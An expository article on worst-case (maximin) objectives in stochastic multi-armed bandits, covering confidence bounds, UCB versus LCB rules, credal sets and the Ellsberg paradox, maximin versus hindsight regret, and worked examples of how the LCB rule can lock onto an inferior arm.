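# Worst-case (maximin) objectives in stochastic bandits: confidence bounds, exploration, reward gaps and contaminated rewards

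## Bandit learners, confidence bounds and sets of distributions

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and collects a reward, without seeing the rewards the other arms would have given. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the design of medical trials as the original application. Websites now use the model to choose headlines and advertisements.

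Most bandit theory assumes that each arm has one fixed reward distribution, and measures a learner's performance by its expected reward under those distributions. A more cautious learner has a maximin objective, which means it maximises its expected reward under the worst of a set of plausible reward models. Most of the tools for analysing this objective come from the theory of ordinary bandits.

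### Arms, gaps and regret

In the standard model, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each pull of an arm gives a reward drawn independently from that arm's distribution, which the learner does not know. The mean of this distribution is the arm's mean reward. The simplest kind of arm is a Bernoulli arm, which gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward equals that probability. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5.

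The reward gap of an arm, written Δ, is the best arm's mean minus that arm's mean. Arm B has a gap of 0.1. With more than two arms, the minimum gap is the smallest gap above zero.

Ordinary regret is T times the best arm's mean reward, minus the expected reward the learner collects. Someone who knew both means would pull A throughout and expect 600 over 1,000 rounds. A learner that pulls B 300 times expects 570, so its regret is 30. Each pull of an arm costs exactly that arm's gap, and therefore

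regret = sum over arms of (gap × expected number of pulls).

We can thus bound regret by counting how often the learner pulls inferior arms. The count cannot be zero, because a learner that never pulls B has no data showing that B is worse.

The obvious strategy of trying each arm once and then always pulling the one with the best average so far can have expected regret that grows in proportion to T. The slide deck *Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Kaufmann, shows this with two Bernoulli arms, A with mean 0.6 and B with mean 0.5. The first pull of A gives 0 with probability 0.4, and the first pull of B gives 1 with probability 0.5. If both happen, which has probability 0.2, the learner never returns to A, because A's average is 0 and B's average always stays above 0. Each pull of B loses 0.1 in expected reward, so expected regret is at least 0.02 × (T − 1), or about 200 over 10,000 rounds.

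### How far an average can be from the truth

To do better, the learner has to know how much to trust an average. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives an answer that needs no knowledge of the distribution beyond its range. Let N be the number of independent rewards from an arm with mean μ, and let r be some margin of error. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality caps the probability that the average exceeds μ by r or more at

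exp(−λNr) × E[exp(λ × (sum of rewards − Nμ))].

Because the rewards are independent, the expectation splits into N factors, one per reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The cap becomes exp(−λNr + Nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4r, where it equals exp(−2Nr²). The same cap holds for averages that are too low, so the probability of an error of at least r in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2Nr²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for r gives

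r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean lies within r of the average. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state the same half-width for quantities in this range. The table gives r for δ = 0.05 and the larger radius that bandit algorithms use, √(2 ln T / N), with T = 10,000.

| Pulls | 95% half-width | 95% full width | Bandit radius, T = 10,000 |
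|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.859 | 1.357 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.272 | 0.429 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.136 |

A hundred times more data makes the interval only ten times narrower. To tell A from B with 95% intervals, the half-widths have to drop below about 0.05, which takes roughly 740 pulls of each arm. After ten pulls, the bandit radius is larger than the whole range of rewards, so the interval doesn't rule out any possible mean reward.

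The bandit radius is larger because its intervals must hold for every arm in every round, and because the number of pulls is random. Slivkins gives the example of a learner that pulls an arm twice, pulls it a third time only if both rewards were 0, and then stops. If the arm is a fair coin, the runs that end after two pulls have an average reward of 2/3 rather than 1/2, because they exclude the runs that started with two 0s. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a sample selected this way.

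The usual fix is to imagine that each arm's T rewards are written on a tape in advance, and that each pull reads the next cell. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the average of the first N cells for each fixed N, whatever the learner does. With a radius of √(2 ln T / N), each interval misses its arm's mean with probability at most 2/T⁴. There are at most K × T intervals, so if K ≤ T, they all contain their arms' means with probability at least 1 − 2/T².

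### The UCB rule and why it corrects itself

The upper end of an arm's interval is its upper confidence bound, or UCB, and the lower end is its LCB. The UCB rule pulls each arm once and then, in every round, picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln T / N).

An arm can score well because it has given high rewards or because the learner has hardly tried it. Chen and colleagues trace this approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, to Lai and Robbins in 1985. Versions differ in their constants. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses √(3 ln t / 2N), where t is the current round, so its learner does not need the total number of rounds in advance.

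Suppose all the intervals hold, and the rule nevertheless picks B in some round. B's upper bound must then be at least as high as A's, and A's is at least 0.6, A's true mean. But B's average is at most one radius above B's true mean, and the bonus adds one more radius, so B's upper bound is at most 0.5 plus twice the radius. The rule can therefore pick B only while twice B's radius is at least 0.1, the gap. Every pull of B shrinks that radius. For a general gap Δ, the condition 2√(2 ln T / N) ≥ Δ rearranges to

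N ≤ 8 ln T / Δ².

When an arm is over-rated, the learner pulls it more, and the resulting data lower its rating. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the same mechanism in terms of two acceptable outcomes. Either the optimistic estimate is accurate and the learner does as well as predicted, or the estimate is wrong and the interval shrinks substantially, which can happen only a limited number of times. The greedy strategy does not correct under-rated arms in this way, because an arm that is not pulled produces no data. The correction depends on ranking arms by the upper end of the interval rather than the lower end (the LCB rule).

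*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the logarithmic regret proofs for several well-known optimistic algorithms reduce to the same two steps. First, the confidence radius of an inferior arm falls below a fixed fraction of its gap. After that, the algorithm pulls that arm again only if some confidence bound has failed.

### The two standard rates

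Multiplying the cap on pulls by the cost of each pull gives the gap-dependent rate. Arm by arm, regret is at most about 8 ln T / Δ, and in total it is of the order of

sum over inferior arms of (log T / Δ).

The constants matter in practice. For arms A and B, the cap allows 7,368 pulls of B in 10,000 rounds, which is hardly a restriction. In a million rounds it allows 11,052, about 1% of the total. Bubeck (2016), in *Bandit theory, part I*, notes that refined versions of the analysis reduce the 8 to 1/2, which gives regret of roughly 5 ln T for A and B. Little further improvement is possible, because by Lai and Robbins's lower bound, the long-run regret is at least about 4.9 ln T for any strategy that does reasonably well on all Bernoulli bandits.

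As a gap Δ approaches zero, log T / Δ grows without limit, mostly because it is a loose way of counting regret. An arm with a tiny gap is hard to rule out, but each pull of it adds very little regret. For any threshold ε, arms with gaps below ε add at most εT regret in total, and the others add at most about 8K ln T / ε. Choosing ε to balance these two amounts gives regret of the order of √(KT log T), whatever the gaps are. A modified algorithm removes the logarithm and reaches the second standard rate, √(KT).

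No learner can guarantee regret that improves on √(KT) by more than a constant factor across all problems. The hard cases in Slivkins's proof have K − 1 arms with mean 1/2 and one arm that is better by a margin of order √(K/T). A learner cannot test every arm often enough in T rounds to find the better one reliably. Neither rate depends much on rewards lying in [0,1], since Chen and colleagues prove both, up to logarithmic factors, for rewards with Gaussian noise.

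### Credal sets

So far each arm has had a single distribution that the learner did not know. Now take a coin that pays 1 on heads, where the learner knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One way to represent this is to use the set of all candidate distributions, without assigning them weights. A credal set is a nonempty set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credits the term to Levi and a general theory of such sets to Walley.

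The lowest expectation of a reward over a credal set is the smallest expected value that any member gives it. For a bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, it is 0.4, reached when heads has probability 0.4. For a bet that pays 1 on tails, it is also 0.4, reached when heads has probability 0.6. These two lowest expectations add up to 0.8, although exactly one of the bets is certain to pay 1. No single probability distribution could give both values, because its expected values for the two bets would add up to 1.

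People value bets in a similar way. In the Ellsberg paradox, which Kosoy uses to motivate credal sets, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Subjects usually value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally within each urn, but they value both bets less for the unknown urn. If the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest expected value of each bet is $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

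Replacing a set of distributions with its closed convex hull does not change the lowest expected value. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so a mixture of two distributions never has a lower expected value than the worse of the two. For example, a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6 has the same lowest expectation as one whose probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

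### Uncertainty that data removes and ambiguity that it does not

The unknown urn has a fixed composition, and enough draws with replacement would reveal it. The same credal set can also describe a situation in which no amount of data would reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose a coin has a fixed bias of 0.57, and the learner knows only that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6. After 10,000 tosses, the learner's 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 0.014 and typically runs from about 0.556 to 0.584. The lowest bias the learner must still consider has risen from 0.4 to nearly the true value. This kind of uncertainty is called statistical because it is ignorance of a fixed quantity and shrinks as data accumulate.

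Now suppose that nature, meaning whatever determines the distribution, can reset the bias before every toss to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps in response to the earlier tosses. If 57% of the first million tosses come up heads, the learner has an excellent estimate of the average bias so far, but still knows only that the bias of the next toss is between 0.4 and 0.6. Nature could have held the bias at 0.57 for a million rounds, producing a record exactly like that of the fixed coin, and could move it to 0.4 in the next. The lowest expectation for the next toss is therefore still 0.4. Nature's freedom to choose within the true credal set is called irreducible ambiguity.

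The two are easy to confuse because they can look identical at a given moment. About 185 tosses of a fixed coin, half of them heads, give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of heads. A cautious learner would take 0.4 as the worst case, just as it would for the coin that nature resets. Further tosses narrow the interval only if the bias is fixed. Some changes in the reward distribution create no ambiguity about the average reward. Kosoy points out that if the shape of an arm's reward distribution varies with the history but its mean stays fixed, the ordinary regret bounds still hold with somewhat worse constants.

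Most problems of interest contain both kinds. The learner may not know which credal set an arm has, and data can only partly resolve this. Suppose it is unsure whether nature's interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 or from 0.5 to 0.6. If nature holds the bias at 0.4 for 1,000 rounds, the average will very probably be too low for the narrower interval, which the learner can then discard. If nature stays at 0.55 forever, the learner will never find out which interval is true. Kosoy and Pathak make the same observation about their own algorithm and regard it as harmless, since a learner does not need to know about options that nature never uses. They measure success by maximin regret, which compares the learner with the best worst-case value rather than the best mean.

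Kosoy's traffic example shows where the line might fall between what a learner can estimate and what it cannot. A city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day and then counts trips. The expected number of trips on one road is unknown but constant. So is the expected number of leisure trips by residents of one neighbourhood, but they divide these trips between the beach and the cinema according to the weather, the films showing and even the light settings. The learner can estimate both constants from the daily counts, but it cannot learn how tomorrow's drivers will divide between the beach and the cinema, however many days it counts.

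## The worst-case objective and the regret it defines

If nature can change an arm's mean from round to round, there is no fixed best mean to measure a learner's losses against. Kosoy instead measures them against the reward that someone who knew every arm's credal set could guarantee. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the same benchmark for a wider class of problems.

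### The maximin value

A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. The learner knows a class of hypotheses and knows that one of them, h*, is true, but not which. Kosoy and Pathak set out each round in this order:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. Nature picks a distribution P from h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from P, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner collects the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

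The worst-case value of an arm, the maximin value and the maximin regret are then

v(x) = minimum over P in h*(x) of the expected reward r(x, y),

V* = maximum over arms x of v(x),

maximin regret = T × V* − expected total reward.

Kosoy computes the last term for the nature policy that is worst for the learner, so a bound on maximin regret holds whatever nature does within the true sets.

Suppose a steady arm always has mean 0.5, while nature can set the mean of a variable arm anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. The worst-case values are 0.5 and 0.4, so V* is 0.5 and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 500. A learner that always pulls the variable arm has an expected total reward of 400 if nature holds that arm's mean at 0.4, for a regret of 100, and 900 if nature holds it at 0.9, for a regret of −400. When nature cannot vary the means, V* is the best mean, and maximin regret equals ordinary regret.

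V* depends on the true sets, even where the learner does not yet know them. Suppose the learner is unsure whether the variable arm's range is 0.4 to 0.9 or 0.6 to 0.9. If the range is 0.6 to 0.9, V* is 0.6, and a learner that stays on the steady arm to be safe loses 0.1 in every round. A learner with low maximin regret must therefore find out which range is correct, and can assume the worst only about nature's choices within that range.

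The minimum also runs over expected rewards, so the objective penalizes uncertainty about probabilities but not known risks. For example, an arm that pays 1 with a known probability of 0.9, and otherwise nothing, ranks above an arm that always pays 0.8. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) raises this as a weakness of rules that act on credal sets, because they can accept a severe risk as long as its probability is known.

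### Averaging, maximin reward and minimax regret

Maximin is one of several rules for choosing an arm when more than one reward model is plausible. A learner could instead average over the models or pick the arm with the smallest worst-case regret. In the following example, each rule picks a different arm. The first three columns of numbers are mean rewards.

| Arm | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
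|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | **0.6** | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.6 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.3** |

An arm's regret under a model is its reward gap under that model. The best means under the three models are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, so the compromise arm has regrets of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the safe arm has regrets of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Averaging with equal weights picks the risky arm, maximin reward picks the safe arm, and minimax regret picks the compromise arm.

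The averaging rule depends on the weights. If model 3 has probability p and the other two models split the rest equally, the risky arm has the highest average for p below 1/2, the compromise for p between 1/2 and 2/3, and the safe arm for p above 2/3. The minimax-regret rule needs no weights, but it depends on which other arms are available. Adding a fourth arm that gives a reward of 0 under models 1 and 2 and 1 under model 3 raises the best mean under model 3 to 1, which raises the compromise's largest regret to 0.7. The rule then switches from the compromise to the safe arm, whose largest regret is still 0.6, even though neither arm's rewards have changed. Maximin reward picks the safe arm with or without the fourth arm.

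Minimax regret and maximin regret are easily confused. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing an arm. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, attribute it to Savage and distinguish it from the maximin-reward rule of the statistician Abraham Wald. Maximin regret measures how far a learner falls short of V*, so it corresponds to Wald's rule.

In a bandit where the same model holds in every round, V* is 1.0, 0.8 or 0.4, depending on which of the three models it is. If nature can switch models each round after seeing which arm was chosen, V* is 0.4.

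*Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context* (Yang and Ren, 2021) studies a bandit in which the two worst-case rules can lead to different choices in this way. Before each choice, the learner receives a forecast of a relevant condition, such as a datacentre's workload. The forecast can be wrong by up to a known amount, and the learner sees the true condition only after choosing. One of the paper's algorithms maximises the worst-case reward over all conditions within that margin of error, and the other minimises the worst-case regret. With perfect forecasts the two objectives are the same, since only one condition is possible.

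Yang and Ren describe two cases with imperfect forecasts, one favouring each rule. If two arms have nearly the same worst-case regret but one can give a much lower reward, it makes sense to maximise the worst-case reward. Minimising the worst-case regret is favoured if the worst-case rewards are nearly the same but one arm can fall much further behind the best choice. They recommend the first rule for safety-critical applications, where a very low reward is the main danger, and the second when the main concern is choosing an arm far from the best. In their simulations of datacentre selection, each algorithm did best on the measure it was designed for.

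They also point out that a shortfall in worst-case reward is only a "pseudo" regret, because it compares two arms under different conditions. In the table, the compromise arm's lowest reward is 0.1 below the safe arm's, but its true regret under model 1 is 0.3. The risky arm's lowest reward is 0.4 below the safe arm's, but its true regret under model 1 is 0. The shortfall is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on true regret. Both of Yang and Ren's regret bounds also contain a term proportional to T. This term matches the regret of applying the same rule with full knowledge of the reward function, so it comes from the forecast errors and more learning would not remove it.

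### Who moves first, and when a coin helps

Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 under one model and 0 under another, and the right arm does the reverse. Always picking the same arm guarantees only 0. A learner that picks the left arm with probability p has expected reward p under the first model and 1 − p under the second. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, so choosing the arm by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected reward of 0.5.

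This guarantee holds only if nature commits to a model before it sees which arm the coin selected. Nature can know that the coin is fair without affecting the guarantee, because the learner's expected reward is 0.5 under both models. But if nature sees the arm first, it can choose the model under which that arm gives a reward of 0, so the learner's guaranteed reward falls to 0.

In Kosoy's protocol, nature moves after the learner has picked an arm. A randomising learner then guarantees only the average of the arms' worst-case values, weighted by how often it picks each one. This average can never exceed the highest of those values, so the definition of V* needs to consider only single arms. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, point out that because the opponent in Appel and Kosoy's model can respond to the learner's current action, the value of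 the game is lower than when both sides move at once, and regret measured against it is a weaker standard. In the example, the benchmark is 0 per round when nature can respond and 0.5 when both sides move at once, and a regret bound proved for the first case does not carry over to the second.

This framework also covers a learner with a coin that nature cannot see. Kosoy notes that zero-sum games with simultaneous moves are a special case of the framework. One way to represent them is to add an arm for "flip the coin and pull the arm it selects". In the example, this arm has a mean of 0.5 whichever model nature chooses, so its worst-case value is 0.5.

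Whether the learner has such a coin depends on the environment. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa extend credal sets to long sequences of decisions without assuming that the learner has private randomness. They treat a random number generator as part of the environment, so it may be biased, insecure or missing. The economics literature draws the same distinction in terms of when the coin is tossed. According to *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), tossing it after the uncertainty has resolved can hedge against that uncertainty, but tossing it beforehand leaves the person with an ambiguous bet whichever way it lands.

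### The cost of a weaker benchmark

In the earlier example, the steady arm has mean 0.5 and the variable arm has a mean between 0.4 and 0.9. Suppose nature holds the variable arm's mean at 0.9 for all 1,000 rounds. A learner that always pulls the steady arm has an expected total reward of 500 and no maximin regret. Always pulling the variable arm would have given an expected total of 900. Hindsight regret compares the learner with the best single arm for the means nature actually chose, so here it is 400.

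Hindsight regret is always at least as large as maximin regret. Whatever nature chose, the arm with the highest worst-case value would have earned at least V* per round in expectation, so the best arm in hindsight would have earned at least T × V*. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the same reasoning to order the two benchmarks for games.

How much reward a learner can miss under the weaker benchmark depends on its class of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy observe that an environment may be consistent with several hypotheses, and that a learner with low regret under all of them must do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that the variable arm's mean is exactly 0.9. As long as nature behaves that way, a low-regret learner has to earn close to 900. It can earn as little as 500 only if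 every hypothesis consistent with nature's behaviour allows the variable arm's mean to drop to 0.5 or below.

With few arms, there may be no reason to accept the weaker benchmark. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, in which nature sets every arm's reward before each pull, achieve hindsight regret of order √(KT log K). These bounds grow with the number of arms unless the reward depends on the arm in some regular way. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor sets a patient's doses of several drugs each month, and one symptom depends on the patient's history in ways nobody can model. The doctor has infinitely many possible doses to choose from, and a small change in dose might have a large effect, so the adversarial bounds do not apply.

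A comparison in hindsight is also hard to define when nature reacts to the learner. In Kosoy's protocol, nature chooses a distribution only for the arm the learner actually pulled, so the rewards of the other arms are undefined. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose comparing the learner's reward with what it would have received by pulling one fixed arm from the start, with nature reacting to those pulls instead. They call the difference policy regret, and prove that for every learner, some adversary makes it grow in proportion to T.

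Their proof uses an adversary that reacts only to the first pull. If the learner starts with a certain arm, every later reward is 0, whichever arm it pulls. Otherwise every later reward is 1. With two arms, the learner starts with one of them with probability at least 1/2, and the adversary chooses that arm to trigger the zeros. The learner therefore loses at least (T − 1)/2 in expectation compared with always pulling the other arm. Standard hindsight regret is zero here, because both arms give the same reward in every round after the first. Maximin regret doesn't capture the loss either, because if nature can set every reward to 0, V* is 0 and every learner meets the benchmark. Arora and colleagues do obtain policy regret of order T^(2/3) for ordinary K-armed bandits when the adversary remembers only a limited number of past rounds.

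The two benchmarks differ most when each decision has many steps. Tian and colleagues study Markov games, in which two players act at each of H steps and their actions determine the rewards and the next state. The learner does not see the opponent's actions. In their hard case, the learner earns the high reward only by getting every bit of an H-bit code right. The opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random, so the learner gets no information until the final reward. This is as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms. Regret against the best policy in hindsight over T episodes is at least of the order of √(2^H × T), or of T if that is smaller. With 20 steps there are about a million codes, so regret stays proportional to the number of episodes until that number reaches the order of a million. Tian and colleagues achieve regret of the order of T^(2/3) against the value of the game, and Appel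 and Kosoy cite this contrast as their reason for using maximin regret. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that competing with the best policy in hindsight is statistically intractable even when the learner sees the opponent's actions.

Other useful benchmarks lie between these two. Liu and colleagues compute the value of the game as if the opponent could use only the policies it actually played during the T episodes. This benchmark equals the hindsight one if the opponent never changes its policy, and falls towards the ordinary value of the game as the opponent's behaviour becomes more varied. In the example with the steady and variable arms, the corresponding benchmark would be 0.9 per round if nature stayed at 0.9 throughout. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same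 group, proves regret of order √T against this benchmark for any opponent, although the algorithm is not computationally efficient. In both papers, the opponent may react to earlier episodes but cannot see the learner's random draws in advance.

### Safety and low hindsight regret together

Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, asked whether a learner could keep nearly all the safety of minimax play and still have low hindsight regret. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A standard learning algorithm would exploit that opponent, but could lose on the order of √T over T rounds to a stronger one.

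Their algorithm plays the safe strategy most of the time and a learning algorithm with a small probability α. Whenever the safe strategy's estimated cost is much higher than that of some alternative, it doubles α and restarts the learning algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 rounds, α would start at about 0.2%. By the time the algorithm takes more risk, it has already outperformed the safe strategy by enough to cover the possible losses. However long the game lasts, its total expected loss relative to the safe strategy is at most 1, the largest possible cost in a single round. Its hindsight regret is of the order of √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors, where δ is the lowest probability with which the safe strategy plays any move.

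The result requires δ to be above zero, which means the safe strategy must play every move with positive probability. Such a strategy collects data about every move at no extra risk, whereas playing a single safe arm gives no information about the others. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) had already shown how much this lack of information can increase regret. With two arms, the product of the worst-case regrets relative to each arm must be at least T, up to a constant factor. Over 10,000 rounds, both regrets can be around 100, but reducing one to 10 raises the other to around 1,000, and keeping one constant makes the other grow in proportion to T. If nature moves after seeing the learner's choice, the maximin strategy is a single arm, so the result of Müller and colleagues does not apply. If the safe strategy leaves out only some of the moves, the algorithm can run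 on the rest. It is then just as safe, but can use only those remaining moves to exploit a weak opponent.

### The case for maximin, and the objection to it

Maximin's main empirical support is that it accounts for Ellsberg's choices, which no single probability distribution can. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms. Four of the axioms are standard: a person can rank all the options consistently, small changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference, an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the person prefers at least one option to another. The other two deal with mixtures of bets.

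If the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, a maximin chooser values each $100 bet on the unknown urn at $40. A half-and-half mixture of the bets on red and black gives a 50% chance of $100 whichever colour comes up, so the chooser values it at $50. The standard independence axiom rules out this preference for the mixture, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good bets is exactly as good as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace it with certainty-independence, which says that mixing two bets with the same constant option in the same proportion never changes their order. Their uncertainty-aversion axiom says that a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either.

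Anyone who satisfies all six axioms chooses as if they had a utility function and a closed convex set of probability distributions, and ranked options by their lowest expected utility over the set. Their choices determine the set uniquely, so the theorem supports the form of the rule but does not specify how large the set should be. It also concerns a single ranking of options, so it does not cover how a learner should explore.

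Ellsberg's choices are less clear evidence when a coin is available. Someone facing the unknown urn can flip a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and then has an even chance of winning, no matter what the urn contains. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) credits this argument to Raiffa, and points out that whether the classical models can explain Ellsberg's choices depends on whether the coin is an option.

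A more basic objection is that maximin ignores likely gains. If model 3 in the table has a probability of only 1%, the risky arm's average reward is 0.891, but maximin still picks the safe arm with 0.4. Defenders reply that a learner who knows that probability should not put all three models in one credal set. They argue that the set should contain only what the learner cannot assign probabilities to or learn about, since maximin's caution depends on the set.

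A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's post tests this reply by imagining a gambler who plays a bandit while a meteor might strike at any time. If every action is equally bad when the meteor hits, the possibility has no effect on the choice. But the commenter points out that some actions, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, would still have value, so a maximin chooser might spend its time on those. For example, suppose the best arm is worth 0.6 normally and 0 if the meteor hits, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 normally and 0.2 if it hits. If a single credal set covers both cases, the worst-case values are 0 for the arm and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so the gambler says goodbye.

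According to the reply in the discussion, this holds for complete ignorance about the meteor, but not for a gambler who can put probabilities on whole hypotheses. Suppose the gambler gives 95% to the hypothesis that the game continues normally and 5% to one under which anything can happen. If the gambler takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages, the arm is worth 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57 and saying goodbye is worth 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the gambler keeps playing.

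This answers the objection only if someone can choose the sets well. If the sets let nature do anything, every arm has a worst-case value of 0, and a learner can meet the benchmark without learning anything. The guarantee no longer applies if the sets leave out something nature actually does.

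## What happens when the learner picks the highest lower confidence bound

A learner designed to achieve low maximin regret does not know the true reward model, so a natural cautious approach is to judge each arm by its worst case over all models that the data have not yet ruled out. If these are the models inside the arms' confidence intervals, the learner picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound.

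### Deriving the LCB rule

Suppose each arm has a fixed mean, and the learner's confidence interval for arm i runs from Lᵢ to Uᵢ. A model is plausible if it puts every arm's mean inside that arm's interval. The lowest mean that any plausible model gives arm i is then Lᵢ, so the maximin choice is the arm with the highest value of

Lᵢ = average reward − √(2 ln T / N).

The lower confidence bound is the UCB formula with a minus sign in front of the radius, so an arm with little data gets a penalty instead of a bonus.

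All the arms are at their worst when every mean is at the lower end of its interval, so choosing an arm at random gives the learner no extra protection. Whether the means are chosen before or after the learner picks an arm, the best expected reward the learner can guarantee is the highest lower bound.

The derivation also works when the arms share unknown parameters. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, with the same unknown weights for every arm. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) defines an arm's lower bound as its lowest mean over all the weights in a confidence set. The weights that give this lowest mean may differ from arm to arm.

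The LCB rule takes the worst case over the learner's uncertainty about the arms' means, which the maximin objective does not require. With fixed means, V* is the best arm's mean, but the rule treats the learner's uncertainty as if an opponent could exploit it. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true means, the rule guarantees an expected reward of at least the highest lower bound in every round, but that bound can be far below V*.

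### Why a neglected arm stays neglected

An arm's lower bound is its average reward minus its confidence radius. Each pull shrinks the radius, which pushes the bound up, but the new reward can move the average either way. With the radius for 10,000 rounds, an arm's second to sixth pulls raise its lower bound whatever the rewards. After 100 pulls, the next pull lowers the bound only if its reward is more than about 0.22 below the arm's average.

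Pulling the leading arm tends to raise its lower bound, while the bounds of the other arms do not move. As the leader's pulls accumulate, its lower bound approaches its true mean. The learner switches to another arm only if the leader's bound drops below that arm's. A good arm with a few unlucky rewards can be left with a bound well below a mediocre leader's, and without further pulls that bound is not corrected. Under the UCB rule, by contrast, pulling an overestimated arm lowers its score.

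Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB).

With probability 0.1, arm 2 gives a reward of 0 on its only trial. Both radii are 4.29, so the lower bounds are 0.5 − 4.29 = −3.79 for arm 1 and 0 − 4.29 = −4.29 for arm 2. The learner pulls arm 1 and gets 0.5 again. Arm 1's average stays at 0.5 and its radius falls to 3.03, so its lower bound rises to −2.53. Every later pull raises this bound further, so the learner never returns to arm 2. Each pull of arm 1 gives 0.4 less expected reward than a pull of arm 2, so this outcome adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per round to the expected regret.

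With probability 0.9, arm 2 gives a reward of 1 and the learner correctly chooses it in every later round. Expected regret, including the one trial of arm 1, is 0.4 + 0.04 × (T − 2), or about 400 over 10,000 rounds.

The UCB rule recovers quickly from the same bad start. After arm 2 gives a reward of 0, the upper bounds are 4.79 for arm 1 and 4.29 for arm 2, so the learner pulls arm 1 again. That lowers arm 1's upper bound to 3.53, and the learner retries arm 2 in the fourth round. Arm 1's average is always 0.5, so as long as arm 2's interval contains its true mean, the rule cannot pick arm 1 once the radius of arm 1's interval falls below 0.4. This takes at most 116 pulls of arm 1, which add at most about 46 to the regret.

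The table compares the two rules' expected regret on these arms. The UCB figures are estimates of where the two upper bounds are equal, assuming arm 2's average equals its true mean.

| Rounds | LCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 67 |

The LCB rule does better for the first 300 rounds or so, because it usually settles on arm 2 straight away, while the UCB rule keeps checking arm 1.

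The lock-in depends on letting lower bounds go below zero. Rewards cannot be negative, so a learner might replace negative bounds with 0. Both arms would then tie, and breaking ties at random would give arm 2 more trials. It takes 74 pulls for arm 1's bound to rise above 0, but typically only about 23 for arm 2's, so the learner would usually discover the better arm. This exploration comes from the ties, not from the rule. If the learner had already pulled arm 1 a hundred times, the arms would not tie, and after one bad draw from arm 2 the learner would again never return to it.

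Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) use the same mechanism to prove a general lower bound in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. Their learner starts with logged data, meaning rewards from earlier pulls that it did not choose. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The best arm's rewards have a mean of 0.5 + 1/√m and a standard deviation of 1, and only m of them are logged. With probability at least 0.15, those m rewards average less than 0.5, and the LCB rule then never pulls the best arm. With m = 100, never pulling it loses 0.1 per round on average, so expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 150.

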